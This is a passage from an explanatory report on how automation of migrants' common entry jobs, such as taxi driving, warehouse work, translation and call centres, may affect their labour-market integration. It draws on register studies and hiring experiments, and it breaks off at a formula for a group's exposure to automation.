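# Automation of low-barrier entry jobs and the economic integration of migrants

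## Why newcomers start in driving, warehouses, translation and call centres

Many migrants earn their first income in a new country from a fairly short list of jobs, including driving a taxi or van, packing orders in a warehouse, translating or interpreting, and answering phones in a call centre. The work differs widely, but recent arrivals have a realistic chance of getting these jobs. Machines and software, from robotaxis to translation programs, now do part of the work that people used to do in them. If the jobs become scarcer, newcomers may lose a way into the labour market.

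A migrant is a person living in a country other than the one where they were born, regardless of their citizenship or how long ago they moved. American sources mostly use the word "immigrant". A refugee is a migrant whom a country admits for protection. Refugees usually don't have a job arranged before leaving home, while labour migrants often do.

Economic integration is the narrowing over time of gaps in employment, earnings and job level between migrants and comparable native-born workers. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Foreign-Born Workers* (2026), median weekly earnings for full-time employees in 2025 were $1,059 for the foreign-born and $1,236 for the native-born. This gap of about 14% is not adjusted for differences in schooling, occupation or region. Among workers with at least a bachelor's degree, the foreign-born median was slightly higher than the native-born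 median.

A low-barrier entry job is one that a newcomer can get without local credentials or experience, and often with limited command of the local language. Automation means using machines or software for tasks that people did before. Because it can take over some of a job's tasks without eliminating the job, researchers use the term exposure for the share of a job's tasks that a technology *could* do. If software could handle six of the ten tasks a call-centre agent does in a day, and the tasks count equally, the job's exposure is 60%. Exposure doesn't measure how many agents would then lose their jobs.

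### What stands in a newcomer's way

Language barriers limit which jobs newcomers can do and whether they can read job advertisements or get through interviews. Foreign credentials, such as an engineering degree, may count for little until a licensing body or an employer recognises them. Employers like local experience and a former boss they can ring up, and newcomers have neither. They also lack the friends of friends through whom people hear of openings. Discrimination is a further barrier, and it can persist after the other problems are gone.

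In *Taxi drivers*, Slavnic (2015) follows one man, Adem, through the Swedish labour market. Adem had an education and long work experience and tried hard to use both, but he could not get into a suitable career and ended up driving a taxi in Malmö. His case shows that people may take low-barrier jobs after failing to find suitable work elsewhere, and that those who do these jobs need not be unskilled, though one life story can't show how common this is.

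Sociologists have a more general version of the same idea, the "dual" labour market. Its primary sector offers good pay, security and promotion, and its secondary sector offers little of these. *A Tailspin for Taxi Drivers* (Staalhane and Vassenden, 2022) summarises the research by comparing the labour market to an hourglass, with jobs at the top and bottom and few in between. Migrants who lack recognised qualifications, don't speak the local language fluently or face discrimination have trouble reaching the upper half, and employers in the lower half come to rely on them.

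Legal status is the one barrier that a government can raise or lower overnight. CLASP (2026), a US advocacy group, argues that the federal government has made it harder for immigrant workers to support their families by moving against Temporary Protected Status (permission to stay for people from countries in crisis) and protections for people who arrived as children.

Trucking is a sharper example. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Enforcing Commonsense Rules of the Road for America's Truck Drivers* records that the US State Department paused work visas for commercial truck drivers in August 2025. The truck-safety regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), then restricted the commercial licences that states issue to foreign nationals without permanent residence. Under FMCSA's *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses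 (CDL)* (2026), in force since 16 March 2026, only holders of three types of employment-based visa qualify, those for temporary farm workers, other temporary workers and treaty investors. An asylum seeker who has only a valid work permit does not qualify.

The US regulator, FMCSA, cites safety as the reason for its rules on non-domiciled commercial driving licences (CDLs). State licensing offices can't check a driver's record abroad, and FMCSA points to 17 fatal crashes in 2025 that it attributes to drivers with these licences, though that count doesn't show whether they crash more often than other drivers. Overdrive's *DOT hopes to force 194,000 non-domiciled CDL holders out of trucking* reports that about 200,000 such licences exist and that the rules would push out some 190,000 drivers, around 5% of all commercial licence holders, as renewals come due.

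### What each job asks for

To drive for pay, a newcomer needs a licence rather than an employer's approval. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs* lists no formal educational credential for entry and gives median pay in 2024 as $36,660 a year. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2020 TLC Factbook* (2020) reports that applicants took a 24-hour course and then an 80-question exam on traffic safety, customer service, geography and the city's human rights law. They could do both in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, Russian, Spanish or Urdu. The Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) also lists a drug test, fingerprinting, a defensive-driving course and training on wheelchair-accessible vehicles. This is a fair amount of paperwork, but none of it requires a local reference or depends on whether a hiring manager likes the applicant's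 accent.

Driving does require money. The city stopped issuing most new for-hire vehicle licences in 2018, so a driver without one has to rent a car from someone who has one. In the Commission's *Initial Results from TLC Driver Feedback Survey* (2026), one respondent put the rent at $3,000 a month, or $5,000 for a yellow taxi, and others also complained about the cost of renting. A newcomer with savings, or with a relative who has savings, can get past this barrier much faster than they could requalify as an engineer.

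Some drivers see the job as more than a last resort. Oppegaard (2024), in *A step up*, did extensive fieldwork among taxi-app drivers in Oslo who had very few other openings in Norway. They regarded driving as an improvement because of the comfortable work environment, the lack of a supervisor, the flexible hours and the chance of good earnings, though the long hours frustrated them.

Warehousing mainly lowers the language barrier. Much of the work consists of finding, moving and scanning items, and a supervisor can demonstrate the task instead of explaining it. Using a handheld scanner that displays a shelf number and a quantity takes very little reading. Workers need no capital and usually no diploma, but the pay is low and the work is physically hard. The Economic Policy Institute's *Immigrants comprise a significant share of workers* (2025) reports a 2024 median wage of $19.98 an hour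 in transport and material moving, the broad group that includes both drivers and warehouse workers. That was 21% below the national median.

In translation, customers pay for the migrant's first language, which is no help in most local jobs. But translation is a low-barrier job only in the sense that migrants already speak one of the languages. Legal or medical work also demands excellent writing in the target language and knowledge of the subject, and courts and hospitals often ask for a certificate. Many professional translators have university degrees. The easier work is informal or occasional, such as interpreting at a school meeting or taking small jobs from an agency that can't find another Tigrinya speaker.

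Call centres require fluent speech but few diplomas, and employers typically train new agents themselves. Sometimes the job requires the local language, which suits migrants who grew up speaking it in another country, and sometimes it requires the migrant's own language, because the company serves customers in the country the migrant left. Someone who can barely follow a conversation in the callers' language will not be hired, but could start warehouse work right away.

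The four jobs suit different people. A farmer with little schooling who doesn't speak the local language might manage warehouse work and, after a while, driving. A lawyer who already speaks the language well might find call centre work easy to get and translation possible. None of the four jobs ends discrimination, though self-employed workers don't need a hiring manager to choose them. *Immigrants Are Major Contributors to the U.S. Transportation, Warehousing, and Utilities industry* (2026), published by FWD.us, a group that favours immigration, counts 544,000 self-employed people among the 2,668,000 immigrants in those industries, or about one in five.

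### How many of the workers are migrants

The best official US figures come from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose household survey defines the foreign-born as residents who were not US citizens at birth. (This is slightly narrower than "migrant" as defined above, since it leaves out people born abroad to an American parent.) The survey includes undocumented workers but can't identify them. The Bureau publishes the occupational mix of foreign-born and native-born workers separately, and multiplying each mix by total employment gives these shares for 2025:

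| Job | Official group that contains it | Foreign-born share of the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving and warehouse handling | Transportation and material moving | about 24% |
| Call-centre work | Office and administrative support | about 13% |
| Translation and interpreting | Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | about 13% |
| All employed people | | about 19% |

The groups are very broad. The first row is still of some use, because drivers and people who move goods by hand make up much of that group. The other two are of almost no use for translators and call-centre agents. Translators are grouped with athletes and graphic designers, so the share among translators could be far higher than the 13% for the whole category. Call-centre agents are likewise counted with secretaries and clerks.

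Richwine (2025), in *Jobs Americans Will Do*, used finer census categories, survey data for 2019 to 2023 and the same definition of foreign-born. He found that taxi driving was one of only five civilian occupations, out of 525, with an immigrant majority. The immigrant share must have been between 50% and 60%, since only manicurists and pedicurists exceeded 60%. Richwine writes for the Center for Immigration Studies, which wants less immigration, and he argues that native-born Americans will do nearly any job. His local figures suggest that taxi driving is typically a migrant's job only where many migrants live. In five prosperous metropolitan areas with few immigrants, including Pittsburgh and St. Louis, 67% of taxi drivers were native-born.

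New York City is the extreme case. Reporting on drivers in 2018 and 2019, the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission found that the US-born made up 4% of yellow-taxi drivers, 3% of green-taxi drivers, 8% of drivers for traditional car services and 9% of drivers for the large apps. More than nine in ten drivers in every category were therefore born elsewhere. (The 9% is often quoted as the figure for all drivers, but it covers only the apps.) These numbers predate the pandemic, and the Commission's 2025 report, which counts 180,169 licensed drivers, doesn't break them down by birthplace. The pattern may persist, since 36% of nearly 4,000 respondents to the 2026 driver survey answered in a language other than English. Immigrants are less overrepresented statewide. USAFacts' *What percent of the workforce in are immigrants?* (2026) finds 8.2% of New York's foreign-born in transport, warehousing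 and utilities in 2024, against 4.7% of the native-born.

The evidence for Norway and Sweden comes from sociologists rather than official figures on occupation by birthplace, so it shows a pattern but gives no percentages. Staalhane and Vassenden call taxi driving an "archetypal" migrant occupation in Norway and say many migrants enter the labour market through it.

An occupation can have a high foreign-born share but few newcomers. By FWD.us's count, about 49% of immigrants working in transport, warehousing and utilities are US citizens, and naturalising takes years. Some came as children, some changed jobs later, and some took a driving job on arrival and never left. The shares show where migrants work now, which is only indirect evidence of where they started.

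### How a trade becomes an ethnic niche

Low barriers explain why migrants in general end up driving taxis, but not why migrants from different countries end up in different parts of the trade. In the Commission's 2018–2019 figures, 23% of New York's yellow-taxi drivers came from Bangladesh, while 31% of drivers for the traditional car services came from the Dominican Republic, even though both groups had to take the same exam.

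Researchers call this clustering an immigrant niche, or an ethnic niche when one nationality dominates. It usually grows through contacts. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Hit NYC Streets, Sparking Concerns for Taxi Drivers* (Kassem and Khan, 2025) includes an interview with Anshu Gaba, a yellow-cab driver from India who took up the trade 28 years ago because his neighbours in Queens drove taxis and he watched them do it. Neighbours like these can tell a newcomer how the exam works and which garage treats drivers fairly. They can also make up for his lack of local references by vouching for him to an owner who needs a night-shift driver. Contacts can provide capital too. A driver who has bought a car or a permit can rent it to a relative while off shift, or lend him the deposit for one of his own. Each person who gets in this way makes entry easier, but only for others from the same place.

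Migrant groups can also hold different ranks within the same niche. In *The Ethnic Hierarchy of the Taxi Industry*, the sociologist Stålhane (2025) found a hierarchy among Oslo's migrant drivers, mainly between Pakistanis and Somalis, and attributed it to the combination of when each group arrived and what the regulations were at the time. In an earlier study based on interviews with 20 Oslo drivers and three industry representatives, Stålhane (also spelled Staalhane) and Vassenden describe some drivers who hold a permit and own one or several cars, and others who work for a permit holder, commonly on commission. Until 2020 the authorities capped the number of permits.

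When permits are capped, groups that arrive earlier have an advantage. Large-scale Pakistani migration to Norway began around 1970, and most Somalis came from the late 1980s onwards, so Pakistani drivers had perhaps two decades' head start in getting permits. A later group could find work easily enough, but as employees. A ranking like this can appear even if no one prefers their own countrymen, although permit holders who hire through their own contacts will reinforce it.

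In November 2020 Norway abolished the cap on permits, along with the rules that a permit holder must drive as a main occupation and must belong to a dispatch company. Drivers at the bottom no longer have to wait for a permit. Stålhane conjectures that the change may upset the hierarchy but also narrow the route to a better life that the trade used to offer, because a permit that anyone can get doesn't protect its holder's income.

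Staalhane and Vassenden review research that found fewer rides per taxi and falling incomes for drivers after Sweden removed its cap on taxi numbers in 1990. *Meandering rides of the Swedish taxi industry* (2018) also links changes in regulation to changes in the trade's ethnic make-up and drivers' earnings. In Norway, *Development in the taxi market from 2020 to 2023* (Oppegaard, Aarhaug and colleagues, 2023) recorded more taxis and taxi businesses, especially around Oslo, but lower total turnover. The pandemic hit in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of that drop the new rules caused.

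## What a first job does for a migrant's later career

If robotaxis replaced a city's taxi drivers, newcomers would lose the wages they could have earned by driving. They would also lose later opportunities if driving were a stepping stone, meaning a first job that raises someone's chance of getting a better job later, compared with not having taken it. Whether driving is a stepping stone depends partly on what a newcomer would otherwise do with the year, such as looking for work, studying the language or taking a different job. Driving could be a better start than unemployment but a worse one than a year of full-time language classes.

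### What the job supplies and what it costs

The most obvious benefit is money, since wages pay the rent and savings can later pay for a licensing exam or the deposit on a car. Ek, Hammarstedt and Skedinger (2020), in *Low-skilled jobs, language proficiency and labour market integration*, give three other reasons why economists expect a low-skilled job to lead to a better one. Workers learn on the job, meet people who can tell them about openings, and gain experience that gives the next employer some evidence that they are productive.

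Not every entry job provides all of these benefits. A taxi driver can practise the local language with passengers, while a warehouse worker who follows a scanner may hardly speak during a shift. But the warehouse worker has a supervisor who can give a reference, and a self-employed driver does not. Colleagues are more useful as contacts if some of them know people at better employers.

The main drawback of a low-barrier first job is the time it takes. An engineer who drives sixty hours a week has little energy left for language classes or for getting a foreign degree recognised. This drawback is easy to miss because, for the first year or two, the driver earns more than someone who is studying. Employers who see several years of deliveries on a CV may also conclude that the applicant can't do anything else.

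*Stuck at the Bottom?* (Grönlund and Nordlund, 2025) contrasts two theories of how migrants' careers develop. The economist Barry Chiswick's model predicts a U shape, in which migrants drop to a lower-level job on arrival because their skills and certificates don't fully transfer, then climb back as they learn the language and the local labour market. Theories of a divided labour market, like the "dual" one described earlier, predict that many will stay in the low-paid part because few people move out of it. Many researchers have found the U shape, though usually with some gap remaining between migrants and the native-born. In Italy and Spain, however, researchers have found a steep drop on arrival and little recovery.

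### How the earnings gap narrows

The widest evidence on migrants' pay over time comes from a 2025 OECD study by Barreto, Damas de Matos and Hijzen. It uses tax, social security and similar records from 15 countries, covering more than 7 million immigrants who took their first formal job there between the early 2000s and the mid-2010s. The study defines immigrants by their citizenship when they started that job, so it counts some people born in the country to foreign parents. It compares them with native-born workers of the same age and sex in the same year. On average across the countries, immigrants earned 34% less in their first year of work and 21% less in their fifth.

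To find the source of the gap, they estimated how well each employer generally pays all its staff, immigrant and native-born. They could then separate the effect of working in a low-paying sector, the effect of working for a low-paying employer within that sector, and the difference in pay between people with the same employer.

For every 100 a comparable native-born worker earns, an immigrant starts on 66. Of the gap of 34, about 12 come from working in lower-paying sectors (36%), 9 from working for lower-paying employers (27%) and 14 from earning less than native-born colleagues (42%). The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because immigrants tend to live in better-paying regions, which narrows the gap a little. Sector and employer together account for 63% of the gap.

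By the fifth year the immigrant earns 79 for every 100 that the native-born worker earns, so the gap has shrunk by 13. The same method shows which parts of it closed:

| Source of the gap | First year | Closed by fifth year | Remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-paying sector | 12.2 | 1.7 | 10.5 |
| Low-paying employer within the sector | 9.2 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Lower pay than native-born colleagues | 14.3 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
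| Region (the remainder) | −1.7 | 0.3 | −2.0 |
| Total | 34 | 13 | 21 |

(Barreto and colleagues give the sector's share of the catch-up as 18% in one place and 13% in another. The table uses 13%, which fits their other figures.)

About 8 of the 13 points come from immigrants catching up with native-born colleagues at the same employer. This includes the effects of pay rises for long service and of longer hours. In the six countries that record hours, longer hours explained a fifth of the whole catch-up. Moving to better-paying employers adds another 3 points. The part of the gap due to sector barely changes, and by the fifth year it makes up half of what remains. Most of the catch-up happens while immigrants stay in the low-paying industries where they started.

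Few of these migrants move up to better-paid occupations either. In the countries that record occupation, working in low-paying occupations explained 27% of the gap at the start, and changing occupation did almost nothing to narrow it. In most of these countries, immigrants moved up more slowly than native-born workers of the same age and sex. The occupational groups are broad, so a van driver who became a bus driver would not count as having moved, but a trained engineer who left driving for an engineering job would. Many migrants could in principle move into work that matches their education. In Norway, 49% of university-educated migrants who had arrived in the previous decade worked in jobs that don't need a degree, compared with 12% of the native-born.

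The averages cover immigrants whose outcomes differ widely by origin. Immigrants from Africa and the Middle East started 44% behind, and those from the 15 older EU members started 19% behind. Both groups narrowed the gap by similar amounts in five years, so the difference between them remained. The records link employees to employers, so they contain little information about self-employed taxi drivers.

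Some of the catch-up could come from the lowest-earning immigrants leaving the country, which raises average pay without anyone earning more. Barreto and colleagues checked this by looking only at people who were still employed in the country after five years. For them the gap narrowed by 11 points instead of 13, so most of the catch-up is real. But everyone in these records had a first job, so the data can't show what would have happened to the same people without it.

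### Why those who get a job are hard to compare with those who don't

Newcomers who take an entry job already differ from those who don't, because employers choose whom to hire and newcomers choose what to accept. Economists call this selection, and it means that a difference between the two groups' later careers may not be due to the job.

Comparing the later careers of migrants who took entry jobs with those of migrants who didn't can be misleading. In an invented example, 50 of 100 refugees speak the local language well. Of these good speakers, 40 get an entry job in their first year, and 60% later reach skilled work whether or not they took an entry job. Of the other 50 refugees, only 10 get an entry job, and 10% later reach skilled work, again whether or not they took one. In total, 25 of the 50 refugees who took entry jobs later have skilled work, compared with 10 of the 50 who didn't.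 Entry jobs seem to raise the chance of skilled work from 20% to 50%, although they have no effect in this example.

Selection can also make entry jobs look worse than they are. A doctor with savings may wait for a hospital post while a doctor without savings drives a taxi, and the difference in their later careers may be due to the savings rather than the taxi job.

Researchers can adjust for whatever the records contain, typically age, education, family and place of residence. Registers rarely record ambition, fluency or whether a relative owns a company, so although the register studies below are good evidence of what happened to people, they are weaker evidence of how their first job affected them.

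### Low-skilled work in Sweden

Ek and colleagues used Swedish registers, which follow people for a long time, to study people born in Africa and the Middle East who got low-skilled jobs between 2000 and 2017. SNS, the Swedish policy research centre that published their report, says they compared these workers with unemployed people and with people in more qualified jobs. Those in low-skilled jobs later had lasting employment and higher earnings more often than the unemployed did, but the jobs did not lead to more qualified and better-paid work to any significant extent.

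Skedinger (2022), one of the three economists, reports ten-year outcomes in *Enkla jobb bidrar till självförsörjning* ("Simple jobs contribute to self-sufficiency"). About 40% of those hired into a low-skilled job still did such work, another 40% had moved to more qualified jobs, and 20% were not working. The moves to more qualified jobs can fit the report's conclusion, because many of these workers were still in fairly low-paid occupations and some would probably have moved up from another starting point too.

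Grönlund and Nordlund studied how migrants of all origins move out of low-skilled jobs, defined as those that need no schooling beyond primary level. They followed about 64,200 people who had registered in Sweden between 2001 and 2006, at ages 25 to 50, for up to 12 years. About 27% started in a low-skilled job, and only about a third of this group had moved up by the end. The study left out anyone who had worked for less than two years, so the share who moved up may well be lower among all newcomers.

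Whether a migrant counts as having moved up depends on how jobs are classified. The standard classification puts hand packers at the bottom, but drivers and most clerical workers, including call-centre staff, in the middle. A cleaner who became a taxi driver would therefore count as having left low-skilled work. Some migrants move into driving from another job, and automation could remove that step without affecting the job they started in.

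Grönlund and Nordlund also ranked occupations by prestige, or social standing, which puts many sales and care jobs near the bottom as well. By this measure, 60% of the migrants started in low-prestige jobs. Only about a quarter of them moved up, and more than half of those who did were still in low-prestige work afterwards.

Women with little education were the most likely to remain in low-skilled work. Among people with only primary schooling, 58% of women and 39% of men began in such work, and the women were 12 percentage points less likely than the men to leave it. Among the university-educated, this difference was about 3 points. Having children didn't explain why women fell behind. Grönlund and Nordlund suspect that the jobs themselves play a part, since care work, which employs many women, tends to require formal qualifications for promotion, while men may more often advance through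 on-the-job training and contacts.

People whose recorded level of education rose after they started work were 22 percentage points more likely to leave low-skilled jobs than otherwise similar people. Some of them may have had a foreign degree recognised rather than studied further. Only 4% of the men and 6% of the women in the whole study raised their level, and they may be unusually determined, so a typical cleaner who went back to school would probably not see the same gain.

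Refugees who have been in Sweden longer show a similar lack of movement. In *Occupational Sorting and Wage Gaps of Refugees*, Baum, Lööf and colleagues (2020) compared about 100,000 refugees who had arrived before 1997 with native-born people of the same sex, education and similar age, living in the same kind of place, over 2003–2013. They classified occupations as mainly mental or manual, and as routine or non-routine. About 49% of the matched native-born workers did non-routine mental work, the best-paid kind, which includes professional and managerial jobs. The share was 34% for refugees who had come before 1990 and lower still for later arrivals. Refugees from outside Europe were concentrated in non-routine manual work such as care, cleaning and food service (38%, against 15% of the matched native-born). European refugees were concentrated in routine manual work such as factory production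 (42%, against 24%).

Refugees in non-routine manual work earned about 4% more than matched native-born workers in the same kind of work, possibly because they had more skill than the job needed. Those in non-routine mental work earned 5% to 11% less. Much of the overall wage gap therefore came from the kind of work refugees did, and few workers moved between the four kinds. Refugees also had about four years less work experience than the native-born workers, which explained much of the remaining wage gap. Even a poor job could reduce that difference in experience if it starts a career earlier.

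Baum and colleagues suggest that refugees who go into manual work early may find it harder to reach better-paid occupations later. Their data can't be used to test this, because the records begin at least six years after the refugees arrived and don't include the first job. The data also exclude the self-employed and anyone earning less than 60% of the median, so the findings describe refugees who had already established themselves.

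### The kind of first job in Austria

*The Labour Market Entry and Integration of Refugees and Other Migrants* (Jestl and Tverdostup, 2023) used Austrian registers to follow 39,883 refugees and 16,078 other migrants who arrived from poorer countries outside Europe in 2014–2016 and stayed until May 2021. In that time, 63% of the refugees found a first job, after an average of 1,090 days. The other migrants who found work took 450 days on average. Much of the difference is due to Austrian law, which allows asylum seekers to do very little paid work while they wait for a decision.

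Restaurants and hotels supplied 24% of the refugees' first jobs in Austria. Another 20% were in administrative and support services, which include cleaning and temporary agencies. Only 4% were in transport, although agency workers may also have ended up in warehouses. Most of the refugees therefore did not start out as drivers.

Refugees' first jobs lasted 249 days on average. Nearly a third of refugees began in what Austria calls marginal employment, which pays less than a set limit of roughly €425 to €475 a month. Compared with refugees who began part-time, those who began full-time later spent more days in work and fewer unemployed, while those who began in marginal jobs changed jobs more and worked less. These differences may not mean that starting with a few hours a week harms a later career. Employers may give full-time jobs to people who would have done well anyway, and Jestl and Tverdostup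 caution that selection may drive such results. Highly educated migrants, for example, took longer to find a first job than the least educated but did better once they had one.

### Whether employers give credit for experience

Researchers can avoid selection bias by sending employers applications from fictitious applicants. If two applications differ only in work history, and the researchers randomly choose which one each employer receives, any difference in replies must come from the work history.

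During 2019, Ek, Hammarstedt and Skedinger sent 2,184 applications from invented 23-year-old Syrian refugees to Swedish employers advertising low-skilled jobs (*Low-Skilled Jobs, Language Proficiency and Refugee Integration*, 2021). Half of the applicants had worked at a well-known fast-food chain for one to two years, and the other half had been registered as unemployed. Independently of this, half mentioned that they had completed Swedish for Immigrants, the state language course.

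Neither work experience nor the language course made a detectable difference. Employers invited the applicant to an interview or asked for more information in only 3.9% of the 2,009 cases that the economists analysed. Experience could have helped a little, but the estimates suggest at most one extra positive reply per 63 applications, and at most one per 142 for the language course. Restaurant experience didn't help even with restaurant jobs. Women got positive replies three times as often as men (5.8% against 1.9%).

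Nearly all the vacancies were for restaurant assistants and cleaners, jobs that many people compete for. The researchers also skipped advertisements that asked for experience or good Swedish, where these should count most. The journal version, Ek, Hammarstedt and Skedinger (2024), *Low‐skilled jobs, language proficiency, and job opportunities for refugees*, adds interviews with employers and reaches the same result.

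*Gig-Jobs* (Hensvik and Adermon, 2020), a larger experiment, included work for an app-based company. The two economists sent about 10,000 applications in Sweden's three largest cities, from invented young men who had recently left school. Employers replied positively to 19% of applicants with Swedish-sounding names and 10% of those with Arabic-sounding names. For applicants with Swedish-sounding names, an ordinary job raised the rate by about 4 percentage points compared with unemployment, and app work raised it by about 2, although the effect of app work could be due to chance. Neither kind of experience helped applicants with Arabic-sounding names. Employers may have been so sceptical of these applicants that a job didn't change their minds, or they may have expected them to struggle to find work and so not have held unemployment against them.

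Better Swedish does seem to help migrants get interviews, unlike a course certificate. For *Employers' Language Proficiency Requirements and Hiring of Immigrants* (2026), Carlsson, Eriksson and Rooth sent 3,154 applications from fictitious German, Polish, Romanian and British migrants in 17 occupations. A linguist wrote the cover letter at four levels of Swedish, from what someone might manage after the basic course to that of a native speaker. Employers invited about 8% of applicants with the weakest Swedish to an interview and 15% of those with the best, a difference that the economists equate to six more years of work experience. The effect was much the same in typical entry jobs as in skilled ones. Good Swedish helps people get warehouse jobs too, though these may demand less language than other work. Warehouse staff may have to write damage reports, ask hauliers for information and read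 safety rules.

A completed course listed on a CV is weaker evidence of language skill than a well-written letter, which may be why the course had no effect for the Syrian applicants. Chatbots that can correct a letter became common only after this experiment, so good writing may impress employers less now. If a first job improves someone's Swedish, it could help them get the next one even though employers ignore the job itself.

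None of these experiments covers hiring through contacts. A restaurant worker whose colleague recommends him to a friend's company never sends the kind of application the researchers invented. Ek and colleagues think this may explain why low-skilled jobs are associated with steadier employment in register data but don't make applicants more attractive to recruiters. Barreto and colleagues point to similar evidence from Denmark, where the authorities assigned refugees to places almost at random. Refugees did better in places where more people from their own country already worked for good employers. A first job among well-placed colleagues may help a migrant's later career much more than the same job among other newcomers.

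### What happened when delivery work arrived in Austrian cities

The closest evidence to a direct test for driving comes from food delivery. A rider typically needs a smartphone, a bicycle and a work permit, but little of the local language. Degenhardt and Nimczik (2025), in *Is the Gig Economy a Stepping Stone for Refugees?*, studied Austria, where the state assigns asylum seekers to regions more or less at random and they can't move freely until they receive protection. Delivery companies began hiring their own riders in Vienna in 2015 and spread to other cities over the following years. Two similar refugees could therefore gain full access to the labour market at the same time, one in a city with delivery jobs and one in a city without them, for reasons unrelated to their abilities.

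In the first few months, refugees in the cities with delivery jobs were more likely to be working. This advantage was gone after about a year, and in the second year refugees in the cities *without* delivery jobs were more likely to be employed and earned higher wages. Refugees who had delivery jobs available held less stable jobs and were less likely to start an apprenticeship. When unemployed, they were also less likely to take part in training, including language classes. Even refugees who never delivered food seem to have studied less and searched for work differently when delivery jobs were available.

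To check whether the cities were simply on different economic paths, the two economists compared refugees within the same city and month. They compared those whose age group and ethnic community included many delivery workers with those who had fewer such connections, and reached the same main conclusions. They also followed refugees who had taken delivery jobs and matched them with similar refugees from cities without such jobs. Two years later, those who had taken delivery jobs were no more likely to be employed than the others, and they worked for smaller, lower-paying firms even if they had left delivery.

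Delivery jobs did, however, raise employment among refugees younger than 22 and among those who had waited a very long time for asylum. These groups had poor prospects and few assets, so they had less to give up by taking the first job available.

This is much better causal evidence than the register comparisons, but it covers only two years. Someone who finishes an apprenticeship in the third year would hardly have begun to benefit, so a longer study might find a larger loss. Most riders also worked on freelance contracts with little protection. The result may not apply to taxi driving, which may pay better and offer more chances to talk, or to warehouse work, which may offer regular hours.

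### Stepping stone for whom, and compared with what

For people with little education and few other offers, an entry job looks like a good start compared with continued unemployment. The Swedish registers show steadier work and higher earnings for this group, though selection probably accounts for some of the difference. The Austrian results for the youngest refugees and those who waited longest point the same way and don't have this selection problem. These people mainly gain the job itself and then another one like it. Few rise much further, and women with only primary schooling are the least likely to.

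Compared with training or a regular job that the person could actually have got, an entry job can be a trap. That is what the average refugee in Austria experienced with delivery work. Migrants with degrees have the most to lose, since every year of driving may delay their return to their profession. Grönlund and Nordlund did find that better-educated migrants left low-skilled jobs more often than others, so a degree isn't worthless after a spell of cleaning. Hours matter as well. A driver who works evenings to pay for a nursing course has a much better chance of moving on than one who works every day to cover the rent on a car. (Trials of language courses and of policies that push newcomers quickly into any job belong with the policies discussed later.)

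The effect of automation will depend on which other entry jobs and training courses remain. If it removed only delivery work in Austria, the average refugee might find a first job later but be no worse off after a year or so, and might learn more German in the meantime. If it also removed kitchen and warehouse jobs, or if there were no free courses, many would spend longer unemployed. Both predictions rest mostly on studies of refugees in two countries with generous public training. No comparable study follows newcomers who started in taxis, call centres or translation. In a country where newcomers have to earn money from the first week, a year of language classes may never have been an option.

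## Why automation can affect migrants and native-born workers differently

Economists expect automation to affect migrants and native-born workers differently mainly because machines take over particular tasks, and the two groups often do different tasks, even in the same workplace. Which group automation hurts more depends on the machine, because a robot that carries boxes affects different workers from a chatbot that answers questions.

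### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Much of the research uses a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat each job as a set of tasks. A warehouse job might consist of finding items, packing them, writing damage reports and phoning a haulier about a late lorry. The employer uses a person or a machine for each task, whichever is cheaper. As machines improve, they take over more of the tasks.

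Workers also divide the tasks among themselves. Suppose a migrant and a native-born colleague can each pack 40 parcels an hour. The colleague can answer ten phone enquiries an hour, but the migrant, who is still learning the language, can answer only four. A sensible employer has the migrant pack and the colleague answer the phone, although both could do either task. Economists call this comparative advantage, meaning that people specialise in what they do *relatively* well.

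According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, foreign-born workers in the US were more likely than native-born workers in 2024 to have jobs in services, construction, production and transport. They were less likely to have management, professional, sales or office jobs.

*Automation and Low-Skill Labor* (Mann and Pozzoli, 2022) scored occupations in Denmark by how much routine work they involve, meaning work that follows fixed rules. Between 1995 and 2019, non-Western migrants (those from outside the 15 older EU members, North America, Oceania and Japan) had an average score of 0.09 for routine manual work, compared with 0.05 for native-born Danes. For routine mental work, the scores were 0.15 and 0.11. Industrial robots and older software are best at routine work, so these migrants were, on average, more exposed to both.

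When a machine takes over a task, the employer needs fewer people to do it (the displacement effect). But the machine also makes the product cheaper, so the company may sell more of it and need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). New tasks can also appear, such as supervising the machines. According to the model summarized in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which effect is larger depends mainly on how easily machines can replace people.

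The two effects can fall on different groups. In an invented example, a company employs 50 packers, of whom 40 are migrants, and 50 people who answer enquiries, of whom 10 are migrants. It buys robots that do half the packing. Its prices fall and orders rise by a fifth, so it now needs 30 packers and 60 people for enquiries. If the mix of workers within each task stays the same, the company employs 14 fewer migrants and 4 more native-born workers. If it had bought a chatbot that handled half the enquiries instead, the result would have been the reverse:

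| | Before | Robots do half the packing | Chatbot handles half the enquiries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Migrants | 50 | 36 | 54 |
| Native-born workers | 50 | 54 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 90 |

The last column may be too optimistic for migrants. Native-born staff who lose their enquiry jobs can apply to be packers, but a packer who speaks little of the language can't easily move into enquiry work. A migrant who could have been hired as a packer last year may now be competing with a former call-centre agent who has local references.

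Migrants and native-born workers who do the same task may also fare differently when a machine takes it over. In *The Impact of Technological Change on Immigration and Immigrants*, Giesing (2023) points to language barriers, limited contacts and discrimination, and adds that migrants may know less about which new skills employers want. However, people who have already moved country may be more willing to change job or city than people who have not.

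*The Automation-Migration Interface and Migrants’ Labour Market Integration*, a systematic review from 2026, brings these ideas together under the name "Automation-Migration Interface". It distinguishes four linked ways in which automation can affect migrants:

- Machines change the tasks within a job.
- Some occupations grow while others shrink.
- Employers change how they select people, for instance by using software to screen applications.
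- Institutions such as licensing bodies and training schemes make it easier or harder to adapt.

The review found the strongest evidence on tasks and occupations, and much less on what happened to migrants. Someone who can't get a foreign degree recognised has fewer other jobs to move into when a routine job disappears, but this is an inference from the barriers described earlier, and few studies have measured it.

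### How to calculate a group's exposure

Researchers who want to compare migrants with native-born workers usually start with an exposure score for each occupation. They then average the scores, giving more weight to the occupations in which more of the group works:

*Exposure of a group = the sum, over all occupations, of (share of the group in the occupation × exposure of the occupation)*

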